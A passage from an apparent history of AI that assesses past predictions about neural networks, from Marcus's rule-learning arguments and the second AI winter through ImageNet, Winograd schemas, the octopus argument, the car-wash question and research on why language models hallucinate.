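The network's answer is consistent with the examples, which fit "copy the number" and "copy the first three digits and write 0" equally well. Marcus argued that people prefer the first rule, and that this kind of network cannot, because it has no way to represent "whatever the input is" as a variable. He extended the argument to other tasks in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). He did not claim that every network would fail to copy odd numbers. A network that represents the whole number as the activity of one unit can copy any number with a single weight of 1, but Marcus counted that as building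 a variable into the network.

Marcus's experiment counts against networks that have a separate set of weights for each position. A recurrent network that reads one digit at a time uses the same weights for every digit, so what it learns about copying a 1 in the first position also applies in the last. Transformers share weights across positions as well. Marcus might call this sharing a built-in variable, but by that definition nearly every modern language model has one.

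### Seven-month-old infants

In 1999 Marcus and three colleagues reported in *Science* that infants can learn such a pattern. Seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to three-syllable sequences. Some infants heard the pattern ABA, as in "ga ti ga", and others heard ABB, as in "ga ti ti". They then heard both patterns in new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". In the first experiment, 15 of the 16 infants paid more attention to the unfamiliar pattern. Since the test syllables were new, the infants could not have relied on which syllables had followed which. Marcus and his colleagues concluded that the infants had learned a rule about variables, such as "the third item is the same as the first".

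Several researchers replied that the infants might have used something simpler than a rule. James McClelland and David Plaut pointed out that new syllables may share features with the old ones, such as pitch or stress, so they need not be entirely new to a network. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman noted that the infants had been listening to speech for seven months before the experiment. Elman first trained a network to tell whether successive syllables were the same or different, then trained it on the infants' patterns, and it generalised to new syllables. Marcus objected that the "same" or "different" training signal had already supplied the rule. That is a reasonable objection to Elman's training, but it doesn't show that infants were born with the rule, since they might have learned to notice repetition too.

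In a study published in 2023, Atticus Geiger and colleagues removed the cause of the original failure by representing each item as a list of random numbers spread over all the input units. Every unit then helps represent every item, so a new item no longer depends on weights that training never changed. Their networks learned to recognise whether two items were the same, and learned ABA patterns that carried over to new items, without seeing examples of wrong patterns. These results refute the claim that networks without built-in variables cannot learn identity, but they don't settle whether infants learn it in the same way or from as little experience.

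Untrained weights can still cause errors. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that some of OpenAI's language models could not repeat certain strings, including the Reddit username "SolidGoldMagikarp", though they could copy almost any ordinary word. This was probably because the string had its own entry in the models' vocabulary but hardly ever occurred in the training text, so its input weights had barely changed from their starting values, much like those for Marcus's last digit.

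### Variables inside trained networks

Researchers can now look inside a trained transformer for something like a variable. Millière discusses one mechanism, the induction head. When a word occurs for the second time, an induction head finds the first occurrence and makes the network more likely to repeat what followed it. If a text contains "dax wug" and later "dax", the network becomes more likely to produce "wug" next. Nobody programmed this mechanism. It works for many different words, so it is not a table of memorised pairs.

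Jake Quilty-Dunn and colleagues took the success of modern networks as a sign that these networks may implement a symbolic system, as Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma allows. Millière disagrees. In a symbolic program, a variable is independent of its value, so a slot for the lover works the same way whether it holds John or Mary. In the networks researchers have examined, a role and the word that fills it are only partly independent, so the network may treat the same role somewhat differently for different words. Millière calls this a fuzzy form of variable binding.

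Veres argues from computer code that a network's success at a task cannot show that the task involves no rules. Language models write working programs, and the grammar of a programming language consists of explicit rules by definition. But success doesn't show that the network contains those rules either. No success could refute the dilemma if any network that recombines words well counts as a symbolic system. Under a stricter definition, which requires variables that are fully independent of their values, the networks Millière describes have become fairly systematic without being symbolic systems.

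## The second AI winter and the retreat from neural networks, 1984 to 2012

While psychologists argued about whether the mind follows rules, companies were buying expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. Digital Equipment Corporation used one, called R1 or XCON, to configure customers' computers, and by one estimate it saved the company $40 million in six years. By 1985 corporations had put more than a billion dollars into AI, most of it into their own AI departments.

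### The 1984 warning

*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel that the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held in Austin in 1984 on whether the AI boom would end badly. Drew McDermott of Yale opened with a worst case for the next five years, in which the Pentagon's new Strategic Computing Initiative fails to produce autonomous vehicles, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project goes nowhere, every start-up fails, and researchers rename their projects because nobody will fund AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", but he didn't think it, or even a milder version, was very likely.

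Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried. Firms such as Exxon and Texas Instruments had set up AI groups, and he thought many of the staff had learned the subject from a book. He expected these groups to disappoint their employers, whose presidents would then complain to senior people at the Pentagon, and government money would dry up. Schank admitted that he had contributed to the problem. Ten years earlier he had thought he could do certain things within ten years, and he now doubted that fifty would be enough.

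The other panellists were calmer. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, expected a shakeout among the makers of AI computers and expert systems, but thought government funding would not fall and would probably grow. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State predicted an "AI dusk" in which the bubble shrank without bursting. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had built R1, doubted that disappointed customers would withdraw their support, since they would become better informed. When somebody in the audience asked for examples of other successful expert systems, he named several but could not say how much money they saved.

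Minsky was not on the panel, and John McDermott argued against the warning, but popular accounts often credit it to Schank and one of these two men.

### The collapse

The makers of Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp programs, suffered first. In 1987 their customers switched to general-purpose workstations from firms such as Sun, which by then ran Lisp just as well. A market worth about half a billion dollars disappeared within a year. By the early 1990s Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. had failed, and Texas Instruments and Xerox had left the field. Expert systems proved hard to update, could not learn, and made absurd mistakes on unusual cases. Even XCON became too expensive to maintain.

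DARPA's decisions mattered a great deal because it provided most federal support for AI, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). In 1988 the agency cancelled new AI spending under the Strategic Computing Initiative. KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*, a chapter of an online course, puts DARPA's spending on expert systems at $3.6 million to $5.2 million a year from 1986 to 1988 and $3 million a year in 1989 and 1990. Those figures need checking against the agency's records, but if they are right, this spending fell by between a sixth and two fifths and did not end. The historian Thomas Haigh, who doubts that there was an AI winter in the 1970s, argues in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the first real one came in the late 1980s, after a bubble that governments had financed.

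Schank gave no date, but the decline he feared began within three years. He was right that corporate disappointment was part of the cause, but cheap workstations would have ruined the Lisp machine makers even if every corporate AI group had succeeded. Ohlander was right about the shakeout but wrong about the government. Drew McDermott described the winter but did not predict it.

Expert systems were symbolic, so their failure is not evidence of a limit on neural networks, which were regaining popularity at the time. Researchers turned away from neural networks about a decade later, for different reasons.

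### Poor local minima

Neural networks succeeded at some tasks in the 1990s. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik reports results on handwritten and printed digits from the US Postal Service, using 9,709 training images and 2,007 test images. LeCun's convolutional network at Bell Labs had an error rate of 5.1%, which colleagues lowered to 3.3% with new training methods. The human error rate was about 2.5%. The same work led to the banks' cheque readers. Even so, most serious machine-learning researchers had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s, according to *The ups and downs of backpropagation*, course slides by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues.

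One fear was that training would get stuck. Suppose a network has a single weight w and its error is

E(w) = (w² − 1)² + 0.3w + 0.4.

This curve has two valleys, one with its bottom near w = −1.04, where the error is 0.09, and the other near w = 0.96, where the error is 0.69. If training starts at w = 2 and moves downhill in small steps, it stops at the bottom of the worse valley, because every small change from there increases the error. A network with thousands of weights might have an enormous number of such valleys, and nobody could prove that training would find a good one.

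Researchers had trouble training networks with many layers, but Hinton later blamed much of it on starting weights that were too small. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal at each layer by a weight and by h(1 − h), where h is the unit's output, and h(1 − h) is never more than ¼. In a chain of ten units whose weights are all 1, the signal shrinks by a factor of at least a million. The early layers then hardly change, which looks much like being stuck in a local minimum.

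### The argument that large networks must overfit

The other fear concerned new data. A network that is flexible enough to fit its training examples perfectly might do so by memorising their accidents, which is called overfitting. Statisticians split a model's expected squared error on new data into three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the error that remains on average because a model is too simple for the pattern. Variance measures how much the model's predictions would change if it were trained on a different sample. A straight line through ten scattered points has high bias if the true pattern is a curve. A polynomial of degree nine can pass through all ten points, but moving one point slightly can greatly change the curve between the others. On this view, enlarging a model lowers its bias and raises its variance, so test error first falls and then rises. In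 1992 Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat applied this argument to neural networks and concluded that the feedforward networks of the day were largely inadequate for difficult problems of perception, regardless of hardware.

Vladimir Vapnik, a colleague of LeCun's at Bell Labs, had a more general theory. He measured a model's capacity by the largest number h of examples that it can label in every possible way. For a single threshold unit with two inputs, h is 3. It can label three corners of a square in all eight ways, but exclusive-or defeats it on four. Vapnik proved that for a yes-or-no task with ℓ training examples, with probability at least 1 − η,

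test error < training error + √[(h(ln(2ℓ/h) + 1) − ln η)/ℓ].

With 10,000 examples and η = 0.05, the added term is about 0.25 for h = 100 and 0.63 for h = 1,000. For h = 10,000 it is 1.3, which gives no guarantee, since no error rate can exceed 1. The capacity of a typical network is at least roughly proportional to its number of weights, so the formula guarantees nothing for a network with more weights than examples.

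But the lack of a guarantee did not prove that networks would fail. The formula covers the worst case over all possible sources of data, and real data may be much easier to learn from. *Can Neural Networks Do Better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?* reported experiments from 1990 that tested this by training networks on simple functions. In some cases the average error fell exponentially as examples were added, far faster than in the worst-case theory. In others it fell only in proportion to one over the number of examples, as in the theory.

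### Support vector machines

Support vector machines addressed both fears. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, recalls that the work grew out of a comparison of neural networks with older methods that she made in Paris in 1989, and that the invention came in 1991, when her colleague Bernhard Boser decided to implement an algorithm of Vapnik's. The machine separates two classes with a flat boundary and chooses the one with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest example. If each example xᵢ has a label yᵢ of +1 or −1, it minimises

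½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i.

This problem is convex. It has one valley, so training cannot stop in a bad one.

A flat boundary alone would have the perceptron's weakness. The remedy, called the kernel trick, is to replace each product x·x′ in the calculation with another function, such as (x·x′)². For two inputs,

(x·x′)² = x₁²x′₁² + 2x₁x₂x′₁x′₂ + x₂²x′₂²,

which is the product the machine would get if it had been working with the features x₁², √2·x₁x₂ and x₂² from the start. If we code the inputs as +1 and −1, x₁x₂ is negative exactly when they differ, so a flat boundary in these features computes exclusive-or. With 400 inputs there would be 80,200 such features, but the machine never has to list them.

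Vapnik's theory uses the margin to limit the overfitting that so many features would otherwise be expected to cause. If all the examples lie within a distance R of the centre and the margin is γ, the capacity is at most about R²/γ², however many features there are. When R is ten times γ, the limit is about 100. The same ratio limits the number of mistakes that Rosenblatt's perceptron makes in training.

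Hinton called support vector machines a clever reincarnation of the perceptron because they have fixed features and one layer of trainable weights, so they cannot learn several layers of features, each built from the one below. He conceded that in the 1990s they worked better on many tasks, needed less expertise and gave repeatable results. LeCun was less forgiving, telling Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast about the field's history, that neural networks had become a "topic of mockery" although they worked very well, and that it was wrong to drop a method because its theory was unsatisfactory. Both men are describing a dispute they eventually won, but researchers with a few hundred noisy measurements often had good reason to prefer the simpler method.

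*Reflections After Refereeing Papers for NIPS* (Breiman, 1995) made that point with medical images of bones. A neural network classified 95% of the test cases correctly, and a rough attempt with decision trees reached 96%. But Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, also asked why two widely feared failures were less common than theory suggested: why networks with so many parameters did not overfit, and why backpropagation did not end up in poor local minima. He asked how many parameters the networks effectively had, and he wanted fewer theorems and more experiments.

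In the same year Vapnik made a bet with Larry Jackel, the head of his department. Hinton, who was not part of the bet, shows the document in the lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*. By his account, Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand theoretically why big networks worked well on large data sets, and Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would still be using big networks like those of the time. Hinton judges that both men lost. He is right about Jackel, because Breiman's questions were still open in 2000. Whether Vapnik lost depends on how closely a network had to resemble those of 1995, and Hinton paraphrases the wording instead of reading it out.

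### ImageNet, 2012

LeCun stopped working on neural networks around 1996 and returned to them in 2002. He, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio set out to revive the field and adopted the name "deep learning", partly because the term "neural network" had become an embarrassment. In 2007 the NIPS conference refused to host their workshop, so they held it unofficially, and hundreds of people came. LeCun recalls that as late as 2011 a leading computer vision conference rejected his group's paper on labelling every pixel of an image, although the results were better than anyone else's and the system was 50 times faster than its closest rival.

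Opinion changed after the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. The winning entry, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, missed the right category 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. It averaged the predictions of several convolutional networks, some of which had trained on additional images. Without those images, its error rate was 16.4%, still almost ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's.

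Three things had changed since the 1990s:

- **Data.** The competition supplied about 1.2 million labelled photographs, more than 120 times as many images as the postal digits.
- **Hardware.** The network trained for five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Hinton estimates that the computers of the 1990s had been thousands of times too slow.
- **Training.** The units used the function max(0, z) in place of the smooth curve. Its slope is 1 whenever z is positive, so it does not shrink the error signal as the old curve did. The team also trained on shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph, and switched off a random half of the units in some layers at each step, so that no unit could rely on particular others.

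The researchers who revived neural networks also made a wrong prediction. LeCun says they all expected deep networks to need preliminary training on unlabelled data, but good training methods and enough labelled examples made this unnecessary. By 2015 the winning network had 152 layers and an error rate of 3.6%, according to lecture slides from the University of British Columbia.

Geman and his colleagues had thought the networks of 1992 were inadequate for this kind of task, and they were right. But the 2012 network was still a feedforward network trained by backpropagation, so their confidence that hardware would not matter looks misplaced.

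### What the overfitting argument missed

The 2012 network had 60 million weights, about 50 for each photograph in the competition's training set. It did overfit substantially, as the argument had warned, until its builders began switching off units at random during training. The argument had also implied that a network of this size would be useless on new photographs, but this one classified them more accurately than any other entry in the competition.

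Later experiments showed that a network's capacity alone cannot explain how well it handles new pictures. Researchers gave the training pictures random labels, so that a dog might be labeled "airplane", and trained standard networks on them without changing anything else. The networks learned the random labels almost perfectly, though what they learned could not help with new pictures. When trained on the true labels, the same networks did well on new pictures, even though their capacity had not changed. The result also weakens the fear of getting stuck in poor local minima, since training found weights that fitted even random labels.

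Other researchers measured test error as they made models steadily larger. The error fell and then rose, as the bias-variance argument predicts, and peaked at about the size where the model could just fit every training example. Beyond that size it fell again, often below its earlier minimum. This pattern is called double descent. The bias-variance argument does not describe the second fall, which a few theorists had already found in simple models in 1989 and the 1990s.

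A small case shows how extra weights can be harmless. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on one example, with inputs (1, 1) and answer 2. Any weights that add up to 2 fit it, including (1, 1) and (101, −99). For the new inputs (1, 0.9), the first pair predicts 1.9 and the second 11.9. Gradient descent that starts from (0, 0) always changes both weights equally, so it arrives at (1, 1), the smallest weights that fit, rather than at a pair like (101, −99) that gives absurd answers.

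Support vector machines already relied on this idea, since their guarantee depends on the margin rather than the number of features, and the margin is widest when the weights are smallest. It was a mistake to keep judging neural networks by the number of their weights. Theorists can now explain double descent in simple models like this one, but they understand much less about why training leads deep networks to good solutions.

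## Abilities that deep learning was said to lack, 2012 to 2022

After the ImageNet result of 2012, few researchers doubted that deep networks could recognise photographs and speech. Critics argued instead that networks lacked common sense, reasoning and a grasp of cause and effect, and that more data would not fix this. Most of these critics wanted to combine deep learning with other methods rather than abandon it, so their predictions mostly concern what networks could not do alone.

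### Ten limits

Marcus, in *Deep Learning* (2018), listed ten limits of the networks of the time:

1. They need far more examples than people do. Anyone who hears that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21 can immediately say who has one.
2. What they learn transfers poorly. A program that had mastered the video game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle.
3. They have no natural way to represent a clause inside a clause.
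4. They struggle with inferences that go beyond the text in front of them.
5. Nobody can see why they give the answers they give.
6. Their builders cannot easily supply existing knowledge, such as Newton's laws.
7. They do not distinguish causes from correlations.
8. They work best in a stable world, such as a board game.
9. Their answers cannot be fully trusted. One network took a parking sign covered in stickers for a refrigerator.
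10. Engineers cannot easily build dependable larger systems out of them.

Experiments supported several of his claims. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang added an irrelevant sentence to each passage in a reading test, the average accuracy of 16 models fell from 75% to 36%.

Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far", so most of the list describes the networks of 2018. Marcus's prediction comes from his explanation of the limits. In *Deep Learning* (2018) he traced many of them to the failure he had found twenty years earlier, when networks trained on even numbers could not copy odd ones. He argued that a network can handle new cases that fall among its training examples but not cases outside this "training space". He concluded that human-like flexibility would require other techniques as well.

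Some of the limits soon disappeared. Marcus had written that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition, but in 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could use an invented word correctly in a sentence after being given its definition, with no change to its weights. GPT-3 had first trained on hundreds of billions of words, so his complaint that deep learning needs too much data still applies to training. LLMs also now routinely answer questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. When Marcus listed such questions, he knew of no attempt to answer them with deep learning, and he took them as a sign that it needed entirely different tools alongside it.

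### Whether networks only interpolate

In *The limitations of deep learning* (2017), François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, described each layer of a network as a smooth transformation of points in space, and training as something like uncrumpling a ball of paper. He argued that such a network can learn a task only if a smooth transformation solves it and the training examples densely cover the possible inputs. He called this limited ability "local generalization". He wrote that people are capable of "extreme generalization" and can use physics to land a rocket on the moon in a few attempts, whereas a network would need thousands of launches.

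Chollet's main example was software. He wrote that even with millions of product descriptions paired with source code, nobody could train a deep learning model to read a description and produce the program. Reasoning of this kind was out of reach for such models "no matter how much data you throw at them". LLMs now write working programs from such descriptions, so this prediction was wrong. His argument should have covered the transformer, which appeared a month later, because it is also a chain of smooth transformations trained by gradient descent. The fact that he was writing about the techniques of the time is therefore a weak defence.

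The argument did not account for running a network repeatedly. An LLM produces a piece of text, adds it to its input and runs again. Choosing each piece is not a smooth operation, and the loop lets the model carry out a procedure with many steps. Chollet acknowledged in *The future of deep learning* that loops made recurrent networks slightly less limited. He expected researchers to build programming operations into networks, and thought this would be "far more tractable" than generating source code directly. Direct generation has worked well, though today's coding systems also run their programs and read the error messages, which is close to the blend of learned and symbolic parts he hoped for.

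In an interview, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he said that a deep network can at best interpolate between points. Taken literally, this is usually false. A new point is an interpolation if it lies inside the smallest convex shape that contains the training examples, so each of its coordinates must fall between the lowest and highest values in the training data. With N examples and d independent coordinates, the chance of that is

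(1 − 2/(N + 1))^d.

If coordinates vary independently, the chance that a new example falls within the range of 1,000 earlier ones on all 10,000 coordinates is about two in a billion. In 2021 Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and LeCun argued on such grounds that networks working with images almost always extrapolate. Chollet can reply that he means interpolation in the space the network has learned, not among raw pixels. But then nobody can tell from a question alone whether answering it would take interpolation, so his claim that deep learning is limited to interpolation predicts much less. A later textbook chapter, Manning's *The future of AI*, is more cautious, describing models that "struggle" with novelty and with learning programs that generalise, and that are easily distracted by phrasing.

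### Causes and early knowledge

In 2018 the computer scientist Judea Pearl said that deep learning's achievements amounted to "just curve fitting". His argument rests on the difference between observing something and bringing it about. Marcus used the example that taller children know more words. Suppose half the children in a town are older and half younger. Of the older ones, 90% are tall and 80% have a large vocabulary. Of the younger ones, 10% are tall and 20% have a large vocabulary. Within each age group, height and vocabulary are unrelated. Nine out of ten tall children are older, so

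P(large vocabulary | tall) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

If a drug made every child tall, nobody's age would change, and

P(large vocabulary | do(tall)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50.

A learner given only data on children's heights and vocabularies can calculate the first number but not the second, because the data would be the same if being tall increased a child's vocabulary. In that case, both numbers would be 0.74.

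This limit on what can be learned applies to any learner with only these data, including a human statistician. It does not apply to a network that can act and observe the results, or to one that reads what people have written about causes. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that GPT-4 identified the cause in 97% of a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs, though it had apparently memorised part of the set. That year Zhijing Jin and colleagues gave 17 language models problems that stated only correlations, and the models did little better than chance at inferring what caused what. The models of 2023 could evidently identify many causes that people had already described but were poor at working out new ones.

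Brenden Lake and three colleagues argued in 2017 that machines should begin with some of the knowledge that infants show early. This includes intuitive physics, such as knowing that objects do not pass through each other, and intuitive psychology, such as knowing that people have goals. They left open how much of this knowledge is innate. In one of their examples, the video game Frostbite, a network with about 924 hours of practice scored less than a tenth as much as a person with two hours. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero beat the human benchmark on average across 26 such games after two hours of practice on each, but it still did badly at Frostbite. LLMs have no built-in physics or psychology but can answer many questions about both. However, they need far more data than a child, so the argument that early knowledge makes learning efficient remains plausible.

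### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2011 Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed a test of common sense that used pairs of sentences like these:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Since only one word differs, a rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gets exactly one of the two right. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so guessing scores 50%. Levesque also excluded pairs that a program could solve by word association. For example, a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going fast is too easy, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

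At the only Winograd Schema Challenge competition, in 2016, the best of six programs got 58% on a preliminary set of questions. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) collects later scores on a standard set of 273 sentences.

| System | Year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules with web searches | 2018 | 57.1% |
| Recurrent language models | 2018 | 63.7% |
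| GPT-2, without training on the task | 2019 | 70.7% |
| BERT, with training on similar sentences | 2019 | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa, with training on about 40,000 similar sentences | 2019 | 90.1% |
| GPT-3, without training on the task | 2020 | 88.3% |

People scored 92.1% on about half of these sentences. One symbolic program solved 84.2% of a slightly larger set when a person first translated each sentence into logic and supplied the relevant facts, but fewer than half when software did the translation. The hard part was getting the knowledge into the machine, as it had been with Bar-Hillel's example of the box in the pen.

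Kocijan and colleagues, including Marcus and two of the challenge's creators, concluded that passing it did not demonstrate common sense. Word association turned out to be enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences. Yanai Elazar and colleagues had found that scores fell considerably under stricter marking and tighter control over training. Models that chose the right noun often could not pick the right explanation. The task was also narrow, so a model that uses the sizes of containers to interpret a pronoun may fail to use them when planning how to pack a box.

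Douglas Hofstadter raised an objection to the test before machines could pass it. In February 2011 he warned one of its creators by email that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues also admit that their own prediction failed, since they had assumed that a program would need common sense to resolve the pronouns. The scores alone do not show whether the models had acquired some common sense or the task did not require it. Elazar's objections apply mainly to models that had trained on the task, which GPT-3 had not.

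### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They defined form as the text itself and meaning as the relation between the text and what a speaker wants to convey. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and replies in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but the other islander then asks how to build a coconut catapult and, later, how to fight off a bear with sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus could not give useful help because it has never encountered coconuts or bears.

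They tried similar prompts on GPT-2. Its advice about the bear was useless, and it could not complete "Three plus five equals". In an appendix, they argued that no language model trained on text alone could do this sum.

That prediction was already wrong when they presented the paper in July 2020. OpenAI had described GPT-3 in May. The model was trained only to predict text, but after seeing a few examples, it got every two-digit addition right in OpenAI's tests. The writer Gwern Branwen also gave it the bear prompt and got sensible advice.

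*To Dissect an Octopus* describes the island scenarios as "illustrative, not diagnostic". On this reading, good advice about bears would not refute the argument, because the octopus still would not know what "bear" refers to. This position on understanding is consistent, but it abandons the prediction about performance. People's writing about bears and sums reflects how bears and sums behave, so a learner can acquire much of the right behaviour from text. Whether it thereby acquires meaning depends on how meaning is defined. If meaning requires access to speakers' intentions, and text contains none, Bender and Koller's conclusion follows regardless of what the machine can do.

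### The pushed table and the car wash

In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that when you push a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text in the world explains this. GPT-4, released 14 months later, correctly says that the object moves. It may have learned this from LeCun's remark, which was online by then, but later models also handle versions with other objects and furniture. He had probably underestimated how much text describes such things indirectly, such as physics lessons on friction and stories in which somebody bumps a table and the cups rattle.

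Models can still make mistakes about where objects are. In February 2026, people on social media shared a simple question that asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get your car washed. The four chatbots in the original post all recommended walking, and of 53 models in a later test, only five gave the correct answer, to drive, every time.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, pointed out that "drive" is not proof of common sense either, because a model might simply prefer driving. They therefore compared the question with one in which the car is not needed, such as a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card. In seven open models they varied the distance d and measured

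s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive).

Six of the seven models recommended walking to a car wash 100 metres away, and they switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. A model that understood that the car has to be there should prefer driving at every distance. The models' preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way as when the destination was a coffee shop, and needing the car only lowered that preference by a roughly constant amount.

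Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of everyday problems in which a small edit reverses the right choice. Each score below shows how often a model chose the action that satisfies the hidden requirement.

| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
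| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

The human figures are somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to select the problems. Even so, nine of the ten models they tested distinguished the two cases less well than people did. The models' most common mistake was to apply a requirement that did not exist. In a separate set of problems, Li and colleagues report that the models did worst when something had to be at the destination, as the car does, averaging 61.5% compared with 82% to 93% on other kinds. These models have a good deal of common sense but apply it inconsistently.

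### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

Marcus published his best-known attack, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022. The essay begins with Hinton's 2016 forecast that deep learning would read scans better than radiologists within five years. Marcus replied that deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist. He also quoted GPT-3's output about adding a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice and drinking it: "You are now dead." The table gives verdicts on the essay's main claims and some earlier ones.

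| Claim | Date | Status in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No amount of data will let a deep network turn a product description into a program | 2017 | Wrong | Chollet |
| Nobody can see why a network gives its answers | 2018 | Largely true, though researchers can trace some mechanisms | *Deep Learning* |
| Small changes to the input fool networks, and nobody has a robust defence | 2018 | Still true | *Deep Learning* |
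| A system trained only on form cannot learn meaning | 2020 | Depends on the definition of meaning | Bender and Koller |
| GPT-3 cannot reason about the most basic everyday events | 2022 | GPT-4 and later models handle the juice example, but remain inconsistent | Nautilus |
| Deep learning struggles with arithmetic | 2022 | Wrong for ordinary sums, true of very long ones without tools | Nautilus |
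| Symbolic programs beat deep learning at the game NetHack | 2022 | Language models still did very badly in late 2024 | Nautilus |
| Larger models may already be bringing diminishing returns | 2022 | Wrong about GPT-4, a large advance a year later | Nautilus |
| Scaling may not produce safe driverless cars | 2022 | Driverless taxis operate in several cities, but not through scaling alone | Nautilus |
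| Trustworthy general intelligence will need hybrid systems | 2022 | Open | Nautilus |
| Language models produce confident nonsense | 2022 | Still true, though less often | Nautilus |

Marcus had good evidence that GPT-3 was unreliable, but it didn't show how often the model failed in general. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3 (2022)* reports success on 45% of 157 prompts in 2020 and 50% of 80 prompts in 2022. The experimenters had chosen the 2020 prompts to be hard and had dropped those that a related system answered well. GPT-3's answers were also inconsistent. In 2020 it correctly answered that if two of six frogs leave a log and three join, seven remain, but in 2022 it answered five.

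In March 2024 Marcus graded the essay claim by claim in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. He acknowledged "obvious and immense progress", including GPT-4, but marked nearly everything "still true" and would have changed little beyond updating the examples and slightly softening the title. Many of the claims were easy to mark true because they described failures in 2022 or included words like "may" and "perhaps". At least one grade was too generous, since he wrote that driverless cars still had no commercial rollout when Waymo had been selling driverless rides in Phoenix since 2020 and in San Francisco since August 2023. But Waymo's cars also rely on detailed maps and laser sensors, so their success is not evidence that more data and larger networks would have been enough.

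By February 2025, Marcus was claiming vindication. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, he argued that simply enlarging LLMs was no longer bringing much progress and that developers had needed new techniques, as he had predicted. He conceded that he had not foreseen how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, might work. He also counted DeepSeek's R1 model as partly neurosymbolic, because its developers used explicit rules to check some of its answers during training. But those rules are used only in training, and the finished model is an ordinary neural network. A model that writes and runs programs while it works is better evidence for the hybrid view.

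Marcus told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence, and that he had coined the phrase "diminishing returns" there, although his own 2018 paper opens with a quotation from Chollet that contains the phrase. The long-range claim about scaling is still undecided. Marcus also suggested in the essay that deep learning might already be near its limits, and readers reasonably took the title to mean that. GPT-4 was strong evidence against this second claim.

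### Fabricated facts

The criticism that models confidently produce nonsense has held up best. In OpenAI's tests in April 2025, its o3 model gave false answers to 33% of questions about public figures, twice the rate of the older o1. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 18 countries checked about 3,000 answers by four AI assistants to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with sources, and major inaccuracies in 20%.

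Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech offered an explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Some facts, such as a little-known person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. Kalai's team proved that if a fifth of such facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has only learned to predict text, and always answers, should get at least about a fifth of them wrong. The proof builds on the method Good took from Turing for estimating how much remains unseen from the number of things seen once.

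Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess always pays at least as well as "I don't know". Kalai and his colleagues proposed deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then earns on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

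OpenAI reported that its o4-mini model almost never declined to answer a set of difficult factual questions, and was right 24% of the time and wrong 75% of the time. A small version of GPT-5 declined 52% of the questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. By declining more often, it made about a third as many false statements as the older model, with only slightly fewer correct answers. Marcus was right that the problem would persist, but these results suggest that developers can reduce it considerably without adding a symbolic system.

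## Whether larger models stop improving, 2020 to 2026

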